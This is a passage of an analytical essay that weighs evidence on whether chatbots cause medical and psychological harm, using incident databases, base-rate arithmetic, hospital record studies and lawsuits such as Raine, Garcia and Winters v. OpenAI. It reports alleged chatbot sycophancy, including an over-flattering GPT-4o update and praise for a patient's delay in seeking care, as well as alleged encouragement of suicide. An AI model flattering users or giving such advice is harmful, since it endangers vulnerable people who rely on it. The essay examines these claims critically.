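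The entry also has machine-assigned labels, which classify the risk as false or misleading information and list AI as the entity presented as its main cause. But bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so the reply may have been true. The patient's recollection has passed through his doctors, an editor and a classifier, and it now looks more certain than it did at the start.

The database lists five reports for the bromide case, which a reader could easily mistake for five pieces of evidence. One is the medical report, three are news stories about it, and the fifth opens with a general warning from doctors in Hyderabad about relying on AI for medical advice. The only evidence of the conversation itself is still the patient's memory. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, computer scientist Ehud Reiter compares the available sources and considers published case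 reports probably more accurate than the incident websites, a view the bromide case supports.

### "Demonstrably contributed"

Researchers base studies on reported cases, and doubts about those cases can be lost in the process. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) gathered 18 cases, three for each of six conditions, in which, they write, chatbots "demonstrably contributed to severe psychological outcomes". They generated 2,160 fictional scenarios from these cases and used them to test how four language models respond to people in a mental health crisis.

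Their list of cases does not support the word "demonstrably". Most rows rest on news stories, and several of those report what a family alleges in a lawsuit. Two men appear twice under different conditions, so the 18 rows describe at most 16 cases. None of the three anorexia rows identifies anyone who became ill, and one of them describes researchers who posed as teenagers. A row under "homicide" includes a note that no homicide has been publicly confirmed. Some cases have better evidence, such as that of a British man whose chat messages were presented to the court that convicted him of a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. But his messages do not show that he would have given up the plan without the chatbot.

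This does little damage to the experiment. A scenario can be a useful test of a chatbot even if the case that inspired it turns out to have another cause, and the researchers describe the cases as evidence of "possible failure modes". But later writers may cite the paper as proof of 18 injuries. The word "reported", which the abstract also uses, would have been accurate.

Larger projects are less able to read each case closely. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to AI incidents using 9,705 entries from three collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. They represented each entry by a single media article. For the bromide case, the choice of article would determine whether the entry placed the missing warning in the patient's chat or in the doctors' test. They do state that they do not verify whether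 a reported response was carried out. MIT uses a language model to grade the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database and suggest possible causes, based on the raw reports. Such a model can sort allegations quickly but cannot determine which are true.

### Counting incidents

A rising number of database entries may mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate these explanations. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe (SORT). It takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" For Ana's problem, the question could be "Among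 people who consult a chatbot about a missed tablet, how many take a dangerous dose per year?"

The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in two periods. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, "escalating" if both grow, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure grows, and "receding" if both fall. If the evidence is too weak even for a rough estimate, the analyst should not classify the trend.

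Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which someone in the US sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, with a harm count of two. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated a count of between 10,014 and 110,025.

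Nearly all of that increase came from two composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a particular event. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 entries described individual people. Three others reported safety tests, and another was a composite based on a warning from the American Psychological Association.

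The OECD monitor produced 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, three individual cases remained, with a harm count of four. The figure of 110,025 comes from a different database, so four is not a corrected version of it. But both databases contain the same kinds of misleading entry, and someone who counted entries without reading them could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

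For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues turned to usage figures. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell:

2024: 2.4 / 4 = 60%
2025: 4 / 12 = 33%

They classify this trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, they found a 58.6% probability that the trend was "mitigating", a 9.8% probability that it was "escalating", and a 31.6% probability that it was unclassifiable.

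The direction of this trend is more believable than the totals. The researchers took the share of harmful replies from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations and applied it to all relevant conversations with every company's chatbots. Chatbots probably do better in easier conversations, so the true number of harmful replies could be much lower. Even an exact count of harmful replies would not show how many people acted on them or came to harm because of them.

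A database count is a guaranteed lower limit on harm only if every entry is correct, and an entry can record an injury that the chatbot did not cause or a reply that it never gave. The framework still treats these counts as a hard lower limit, on the grounds that the true harm cannot be smaller than the harm already recorded. Mengesha and colleagues argue more convincingly in their appendix that even a database with some false entries probably understates most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported. This may well be true of the total, but it gives no reason to believe any particular entry.

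### Are the databases only collecting signals?

People who maintain incident databases can reply that their job is to collect signals, not to judge cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists discovering new risks as one use of incident reports, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the database's goal as making similar incidents less likely. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident title is not a finding of technical causation.

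Incident databases have good reason to admit weak cases. Drug-safety centres also accept reports based only on suspicion, and a database that required transcripts would have excluded the bromide case, which is a useful warning whatever the conversation contained.

An incident report that serves as a signal must still describe the case accurately, because it is useful only if it directs investigators to the right problem. If ChatGPT gave the patient no warning, OpenAI should consider adding one. If it did mention cleaning and he ate the bromide anyway, that kind of warning was not enough, and the chatbot might do better to ask what the substitute is for. The error in *Incident 1166* keeps investigators from seeing the second possibility.

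A database that stores one case three times can create a pattern that does not exist. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes its results as shifts in the proportion of media coverage, which is what the data measure. Elsewhere, OECD presents its incident monitor as a source of "real-time evidence to support policy and regulatory decisions". Using it that way requires knowing more about each case than that a newspaper reported it.

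The databases also cannot show how often suspicions about chatbots are correct. Mengesha and colleagues point out that somebody must recognise a harm as an AI failure before it can enter a database. Cases where nobody blamed the AI are missing, whether or not it played a part.

### Fields that would show the strength of an entry

Databases could keep including cases with weak evidence if readers could see how weak the evidence is. The table lists suggested fields for this, filled in for the bromide case.

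| Field | Bromide case |
|---|---|
| Kind of entry: one person, several people, a test or a composite | One person |
| Who says what the chatbot said, and how they know | The patient, from memory, as paraphrased by his doctors |
| Record of the conversation, and who has read it | None available to the doctors |
| What the chatbot reportedly said, with a source for each detail | That bromide can replace chloride (patient); "such as cleaning" (origin unclear) |
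| Later tests, kept separate from the original conversation | The doctors' own question, whose answer had no specific health warning |
| Chatbot version and date of the conversation | ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 by inference; date unknown |
| Evidence that the person relied on the reply | The patient's account, and his use of an unusual chemical |
| Evidence for the injury | Bromide level in the blood |
| Other possible causes | His own reading and dietary plan; vitamin deficiencies |
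| Number of independent sources for the conversation | One |

An editor could complete the right-hand column from the medical report in a few minutes. Filling in the sources field would have exposed the error about warnings, because the editor would have looked for the person who said that the patient's chat contained none. The field should count separate origins of the information rather than articles, so that retellings of one account count only once.

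The AI Incident Database could start without new software because its entries already have an optional field for editors' notes, and its guide includes a template for cases where the AI's involvement is uncertain. The OECD could add the same questions to its planned submission form, since the person reporting an injury may be the only one who knows whether the chat still exists.

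## What health records and usage figures can show about a single case

Incident databases list people who were hurt after talking to a chatbot, but not people who talked to one and stayed well or people who fell ill without one. Without counts of both groups, nobody can tell how many of the listed injuries would have happened anyway. A base rate, meaning how often an injury occurs in people generally, gives a first idea of that number. Hospitals and OpenAI have published figures that look like base rates for chatbot harm but measure other things.

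### Coincidences among 900 million users

Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on psychosis at all. Many people will still have a first psychotic episode while they are using it. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, a study of rural eastern England, found 31.2 new cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). The study predates ChatGPT, so no chatbot contributed to that rate. If it applied to the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users whom Morrin and colleagues mention, the number of new cases among them would be

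900,000,000 × 31.2 / 100,000 = 280,800 a year

or about 5,400 a week. This is a rough figure. Half of the English patients were under 24, and psychosis begins less often later in life, so the rate is probably too high for users of all ages. But even a third of it would mean about 94,000 people a year, and any of them could have a relative who finds ChatGPT on their phone. The Human Line Project's 185 reports are few by comparison, so their number alone cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis. It cannot show that they don't, either, because most people who come to harm may never report it.

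Heavy use makes coincidence less likely, but many coincidences would still occur among heavy users. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and found that 13.4% of those who had used generative AI used it several times a day. If the same share of ChatGPT's users did so, and their risk of psychosis was only average, about 38,000 heavy users a year would become psychotic by coincidence.

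Chats about delusions are not rare either. Among the survey's respondents whose symptoms suggested a raised risk of psychosis, 13.3% to 30.7% agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences involving AI. People who are becoming psychotic will often bring their delusions to a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot makes them worse.

Doctors can also expect to hear about chatbots from patients who have come to no harm. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic and found that 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a further question, 121 had consulted one during a personal crisis. In such cases the chat and the crisis are close in time because the crisis prompted the chat.

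Base rates are much less of a problem in the bromide case, because bromide poisoning is now so rare that hardly anyone would develop it by chance within months of asking ChatGPT about chloride.

### The probability of causation

If chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis, some users who fall ill would have done so anyway and others would not. Dawid and Musio's rule estimates the share who would not from the risk ratio (RR), and it can also be written:

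probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The table applies this formula to two invented risk ratios, with the English rate as the risk for people who don't use chatbots.

| | RR = 1.2 | RR = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases a year per 100,000 non-users | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| New cases a year per 100,000 users | 37.4 | 93.6 |
| Extra cases per 100,000 users | 6.2 | 62.4 |
| Probability of causation for a user who falls ill | 17% | 67% |
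| Extra cases a year among 900 million users | 56,000 | 562,000 |

A chatbot could therefore do great harm overall and still be an unlikely cause in any single case. At a risk ratio of 1.2, it would cause 56,000 cases of psychosis a year. But if we knew only that a patient had used it and become psychotic, the illness would be five times as likely to be a coincidence as to have been caused by the chatbot.

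The formula requires a risk ratio that measures an effect and not merely an association. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 53 of the 113 people who used AI several times a day had a raised risk of psychosis, compared with 188 of the 732 who used it less. That is a risk ratio of 1.83, which the formula would turn into a 45% probability of causation. The odds ratio that Buck and Maheux publish for the same comparison, 2.56, would give 61%, because odds ratios exaggerate the risk ratio when the outcome is common. Neither percentage can be treated as a probability of causation, because the survey collected data at only one point in time and the symptoms may have led to the heavy use.

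Some evidence from related problems suggests that poor mental health can lead to dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

Even a sound ratio is an average, and it may not match any individual user's risk. Suppose chatbots multiply the risk of psychosis by 21 in one user in a hundred and don't change it in the other 99. If everyone starts with the same risk, the ratio for all users is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 21 = 1.2, so the formula gives a 17% probability that the chatbot caused a given patient's psychosis. The correct probability is 95% for a patient from the vulnerable group and zero for anyone else. A ratio for everyone who uses ChatGPT would also average over different kinds of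 use, mixing people who ask for recipes with people like Ms. A, who spent a sleepless night trying to reach her dead brother.

A low probability from the formula does not rule out that a chatbot caused harm, because a study can miss an effect on when people fall ill. If chatbots brought psychosis forward by six months in people who were going to develop it anyway, a study that counted cases over ten years would find a ratio close to 1. The formula would then give a probability near zero, even though every one of those patients fell ill early because of a chatbot.

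### Two searches of psychiatric records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients at a Danish psychiatric service for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made a mental illness worse. The most common problems involved delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The records contained more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*, and Futurism reports that 181 of them mentioned chatbots.

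These notes have an advantage over the Human Line Project's reports because staff wrote them while treating the patients, and nobody had to come forward to report harm. The search also covered a defined group of patients, so the 38 cases can be expressed as a share of that group.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched, but this is not the risk among chatbot users, because the total includes people who never used a chatbot. It also includes people whose chatbot use nobody wrote down, and there were probably many of them. If use had been as common as in the German clinic, about 16,000 of the Danish patients would have consulted a chatbot about their mental health. That number is probably too high, because the German survey came later and covered different patients, but the 181 notes are very unlikely to record all the use.

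Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible if staff rarely asked about chatbots. But some of the 38 cases may be mistaken, since staff may have written down a patient's own explanation of a relapse. Harmful cases appeared more often in the later notes, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Aarhus University says the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

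Some later accounts are less careful. In the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) states that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness and suicides. Reiter writes that the notes came from 1.5 million people, which is close to the region's entire population. Dividing 38 by that number gives a rate 28 times too low.

The American study by Bergson and colleagues, which sorted 73 patients by the part AI had played in their illness, used a similar search. It covered 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The 28 patients with "AI psychosis" were 0.013% of the total, less than a fifth of the Danish share. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the Danish researchers counted several kinds of harm and the Americans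 only psychosis, and staff at the two hospitals may differ in how often they ask about chatbots. Neither study compared chatbot users with similar patients who didn't use chatbots, so neither gives a risk ratio.

The Vanderbilt records help distinguish triggering an illness from worsening one. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, but the raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18, they judged that it had amplified existing symptoms. The raters had only the notes, and nobody has validated their categories against other evidence. Still, a doctor with a new patient and little other information should probably suspect that a chatbot worsened an illness before suspecting that it triggered one.

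First episodes were much less common in the other two groups: 3 of the 17 patients whose AI use was neutral, and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Alternatively, doctors may take a fuller history when an illness is new and puzzling, and so hear about the chatbot more often.

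### OpenAI's count of possible signs

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Buck and Maheux cite 700 million weekly users for July 2025, and the total later reached 900 million, so 0.07% is between 490,000 and 630,000 people a week.

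The estimate is large, but it measures signs in users' chats, not harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT that their thoughts are being stolen may have been ill for years, and may get a sensible reply that does them no harm. OpenAI does not report what happened to these users afterwards, or how many showed signs before they first used ChatGPT.

Some of the users OpenAI's system flagged may not have been ill. OpenAI acknowledges that the system has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change significantly. If 50 users in every 100,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would flag about 70 users in total, or 0.07%. About 30 of those 70 would be false alarms.

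OpenAI's figure is not comparable with the incidence of psychosis. The English rate of 31.2 per 100,000 a year, or 0.6 per 100,000 a week, counts each person once, when the illness is new. OpenAI's estimate of 70 per 100,000 a week is more than 100 times as high, but it can include the same person every week, along with people who have long-standing illnesses, people with mania but no psychosis, and false alarms.

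The similarity between OpenAI's figures and those from hospitals is also a coincidence. The Danish figure is 0.07% too, but it is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years. Bergson and colleagues are wrong to write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, because they counted patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, whereas OpenAI counted users and messages with possible signs of illness, whatever the cause.

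### Harms that began in mid-2025

The dates when harms began could also serve as evidence. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 86 gave a month of onset, and most of these onsets fell between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had made it too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. If flattery feeds delusions, harm should increase after such an update, and the reports fit that expectation.

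Reported cases would probably have risen around that time even without the update. The number of users was growing quickly, as Morrin and colleagues point out, so cases would have increased even if the risk to each user had stayed the same. The Human Line Project also began collecting these reports in August 2025. In the reports that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months, so a form that opened in August would attract many people whose symptoms had started that spring or summer.

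The update also does not explain the whole cluster well. OpenAI withdrew it after about a week, so it can hardly explain an illness that began in September in someone who had never used that version. ChatGPT also gained memory across chats in the same month as the update, so the dates cannot be used to separate the effect of memory from that of the flattery.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases of AI psychosis at Vanderbilt date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This is even weaker evidence, because about 57% of the study period came after the release and far more people were using chatbots by then.

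Comparing products would be a better test. If onsets had risen among ChatGPT users but not among users of other chatbots, and had fallen again once OpenAI withdrew the update, growing use would be a poor explanation for the rise. Eighty-six dated reports, most of them probably about ChatGPT, are too few for this comparison. For one patient who fell ill in May 2025, the date mainly helps investigators work out which version of the chatbot to examine.

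### The missing risk ratio

No published cohort study or trial appears to estimate a risk ratio for psychosis among chatbot users. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that little research has estimated the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health. It gives the example of a 2025 randomised trial that compared different ways of using a chatbot but had no group that went without one.

Another trial, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did have a comparison group. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. This is mildly reassuring about loneliness but provides no evidence about psychosis. At the English rate, we would expect 0.003 new cases of psychosis among 183 people in 21 days, or about one case in every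 300 such trials.

Longer studies have other problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Its main finding is that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Everyone in the study was already using a chatbot at the start, and lower well-being is not a diagnosed illness. Almost two-thirds of the participants did not return, and people who had become seriously ill may have been the least likely to answer. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it cannot identify illnesses that were never recorded.

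The largest survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, covered 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Like Buck and Maheux's, it cannot show whether they were depressed before they started using AI.

Psychosis is so rare that a cohort study would have to be very large. Suppose that half the participants use chatbots, that non-users develop psychosis at the rate seen in England, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. To detect a tripling of the risk, they would have to follow roughly 45,000 people for a year. To detect a 20% increase, they would need about 2.8 million. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin rightly ask for longitudinal population-based studies, but a single hospital could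 not run one.

A hospital could more easily compare past chatbot use in patients who have just developed psychosis and similar people who have not. If 13.4% of the healthy group used chatbots several times a day, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a tripling of the odds, and about 3,800 to detect a 20% rise. For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio used in the formula. The researchers would have to ask about use before the first symptoms and check the answers against exported chats, because heavy use that began after the symptoms could not have caused them.

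## Evidence in court cases

When someone sues over an injury, a judge or jury can't wait for a large study and has to decide what caused the injury from the evidence available. That evidence can be much better than anything a doctor or journalist could obtain, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. But the public mostly reads the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and at that stage nobody has tested its claims.

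### From complaint to trial

A complaint is one side's account. The plaintiff's lawyers need some basis for the facts they allege, but they choose the ones that help their client, and the company's reply is just as selective. Kelly and colleagues ask doctors who publish a suspected drug reaction to give the evidence for and against a causal link, but lawyers have no duty to do the same.

In the next stage, discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff can ask for the company's copy of the chats, the exact model version, any hidden instructions, the stored memories and the results of automated safety checks. A user's own export contains only some of these. The plaintiff could also ask for access to a model the company has withdrawn, in order to run the same prompts on it again.

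Defendants can also obtain a plaintiff's chatbot history through discovery. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a teenager, R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The question might make a jury doubt the family's motives, but it has little bearing on whether the apps harmed him.

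If a case reaches trial, lawyers can cross-examine the witnesses. If the bromide patient had sued OpenAI, lawyers could have asked his doctors under oath who added the remark about cleaning.

### The legal tests of cause

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. If the claim depends on a chain of five links, jurors who are 80% sure of each link may find for the plaintiff, because each link passes 50%, even though the whole chain is only about 33% likely. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. A verdict for the plaintiff therefore doesn't prove that the jury thought the whole chain more likely than not.

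The basic legal test of cause is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The relevant conduct is the alleged fault, which may be only part of the conversation. Suppose Ana, the invented patient who took a double dose, sues because the chatbot didn't tell her to ring a pharmacist. The court would ask what she would have done if it had. If she would have ignored the advice, her claim fails. It fails even if she would have taken one tablet and not fallen had she never consulted the chatbot, which would make it correct to attribute the injury to the conversation.

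California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It need not be the only cause. Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies in most cases. The exception is when two causes would each have been enough alone. If Ana's sister and the chatbot both told her to double up, and either's advice would have been enough, a California jury could count the chatbot's reply as a cause, which a literal but-for test would not allow.

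A company can cause an injury and still escape liability if it could not reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence could succeed even if ChatGPT did influence him.

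Courts can also decide that a later act broke the chain of responsibility. American courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act. Exceptions include defendants with a duty to keep the person safe, such as hospitals and prisons, and defendants whose conduct produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Many judges now also consider whether the suicide was foreseeable. A family could therefore lose on this point even if the death would not have happened without the conversation.

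### Getting an expert in front of a jury

Jurors can read a chat log, but they usually need an expert to explain whether a conversation could have produced an illness. In federal courts, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must first show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other specialists accept it. California judges apply state rules that exclude speculative opinions and opinions based on material that an expert could not reasonably rely on.

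Someone who used a language model to label thousands of messages, as Moore and colleagues did, should expect hard questions about how often the model's labels differed from those of human raters.

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, experts normally have to establish general causation before specific causation. To establish specific causation, a doctor often lists the possible causes of the patient's illness and rules them out one by one. This works only if the suspected cause belongs on the list. Judges have often refused to accept case reports alone as proof that it belongs there, and some look for a risk ratio above 2.

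These rules would be a serious obstacle for a plaintiff who claimed that a chatbot caused psychosis. The published evidence consists mostly of case reports, hospital records without a comparison group, and logs from people who had already become ill. A claim that bad advice led to a bad decision is easier to bring, because jurors don't need a population study to know that people act on advice. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots will likely be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

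### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), lists seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint quotes from his chat history, which is the central record in the case.

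OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of the company's reasons, that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules, which required parental permission and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to get around its safety measures.

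OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI is right that nobody should judge a long conversation by the other side's excerpts. But a count of 100 referrals to help is also selective, because it leaves out everything else ChatGPT wrote. Ms. A's logs, for example, contained both sensible warnings and encouragement. To weigh the referrals, a jury would need to see when they came, what surrounded them and how Adam responded.

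Even the full chat history cannot establish whether ChatGPT caused the death, because it does not show what Adam would have done without a chatbot. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway, but they may also have made him more susceptible to a harmful reply. American courts generally hold defendants responsible for worsening an existing condition and for harm to someone who was unusually vulnerable.

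The evidence for those earlier risk factors also needs checking. According to Bloomberg Law's report, it comes from what Adam told ChatGPT, so the transcript records his recollections of his past. Medical records and testimony from people who knew him could confirm or correct that account.

OpenAI's argument about its terms of use concerns blame. A teenager who breaks those terms can still be influenced by the chatbot's replies. The family's response, as The Decoder reports it, is also mostly about blame. They accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that their lawyers likewise promise to prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market. Proof of that could matter greatly to a jury, but it would not show how the chatbot's replies affected Adam.

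For now, outsiders can't check either side's reading against the whole log because OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest.

Raine's lawsuit is still pending. In February 2026, a court order coordinated it with eleven others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets the cases share discovery. Six months later, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit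 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which can be subject to strict product liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character, and that in their last exchange it urged him to come home to it. Her complaint quoted from the chats. If the quotations are accurate and complete, they are strong evidence of what he read just before he died, but they do not show whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

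The company disputed part of that record, telling CBS News in 2024 that the user had rewritten a number of the character's replies himself, which the app allowed. A transcript from such an app may therefore include text under the chatbot's name that the user wrote. Discovery is well suited to resolving this kind of dispute, because the company's own logs could settle who wrote what.

In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and, as Bloomberg Law reports, rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Garcia's lawyers celebrated the ruling, which Futurism describes as a victory on whether such an app can be a product. The judge made no finding about cause, because at this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

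In January 2026, court filings showed that Garcia, Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle. The parties did not disclose the terms, and no jury had heard the evidence.

### *Winters v. OpenAI*

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He nearly died of a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking arteries in the lungs) and blames ChatGPT's medical advice. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* cites a report that this is the first known lawsuit seeking to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice.

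The public record of Winters's case is unusually detailed. The complaint his lawyers filed, *Winters v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), reproduces dated chats and quotes his hospital notes. Winters had a dizzy spell on 4 June 2025 and a worse one on 8 June, during a sermon. He took leave and spent most of the following weeks in a recliner, consulting ChatGPT. It attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and praised his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery". On 13 July he called 911, and the hospital found massive clots in both lungs.

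His lawyers give two accounts of how ChatGPT contributed. In one, ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in the recliner, and the lack of movement caused the clots. In the other, clots were already causing his symptoms, and ChatGPT kept him from getting a diagnosis in time. The complaint cites his doctors in support of both accounts. It says they concluded that immobility caused the embolism, but also thought that a series of smaller embolisms had possibly caused the earlier symptoms.

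The two accounts partly conflict. If clots caused the dizzy spells of early June, the clots formed before he began staying in the recliner, so advice to stay there cannot have started the problem, though it may have made it worse. If something else caused those spells, a doctor who examined him that week might have found no clots. The medical records and an expert's reading of the scans might help establish when the clots formed.

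Winters's dizziness, as well as ChatGPT's advice, could explain his immobility. The lawyers themselves say he could hardly move around his home without feeling faint. Dizziness is a confounder because it led him to consult ChatGPT and would have kept him in a chair even without the advice.

The claim about delay looks stronger. In June he told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, and it replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave". On the day of the emergency, hours before he called 911, it described a tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". He wrote his messages before he knew the outcome, and they show that other people were urging him to get help and that he was discussing the decision with ChatGPT. He also told his hospital doctors, a year before he sued, that ChatGPT was his main source of medical answers. However,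 his wife is a registered nurse, so he had a better adviser at home.

OpenAI's lawyers will probably point to other facts in the same complaint. Emergency staff examined Winters after the second dizzy spell and told him he appeared stable, so if he had clots then, a professional also missed them. Doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms since 2022, which gave him a reason to avoid them. Without ChatGPT, he might have stayed at home or seen a doctor who sent him home.

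Several passages show why a complaint needs careful reading:

- The lawyers write that ChatGPT's advice to see a professional disappeared as he used it more. But they also describe a reply from June that mentioned a neurologist and another that referred to "a skilled provider". A graph tracks these disclaimers over time, with no explanation of how anyone counted them.
- They quote ChatGPT's advice against a rehabilitation programme on 14 July. That was the day after the embolism, so the advice cannot have contributed to it.
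- Some of the wording seems to come from other lawsuits. One paragraph refers to a "fatal injury", although Winters survived, and another to delusional convictions during a mental health crisis, which he does not claim to have had.

Accounts of the doctors' opinion also differ. In the complaint's introduction, immobility "likely" brought on the embolism, but a later paragraph omits "likely". The Next Web writes that immobility likely made the embolism worse, which is a different causal claim. A lawyer could ask the doctors which of these they meant.

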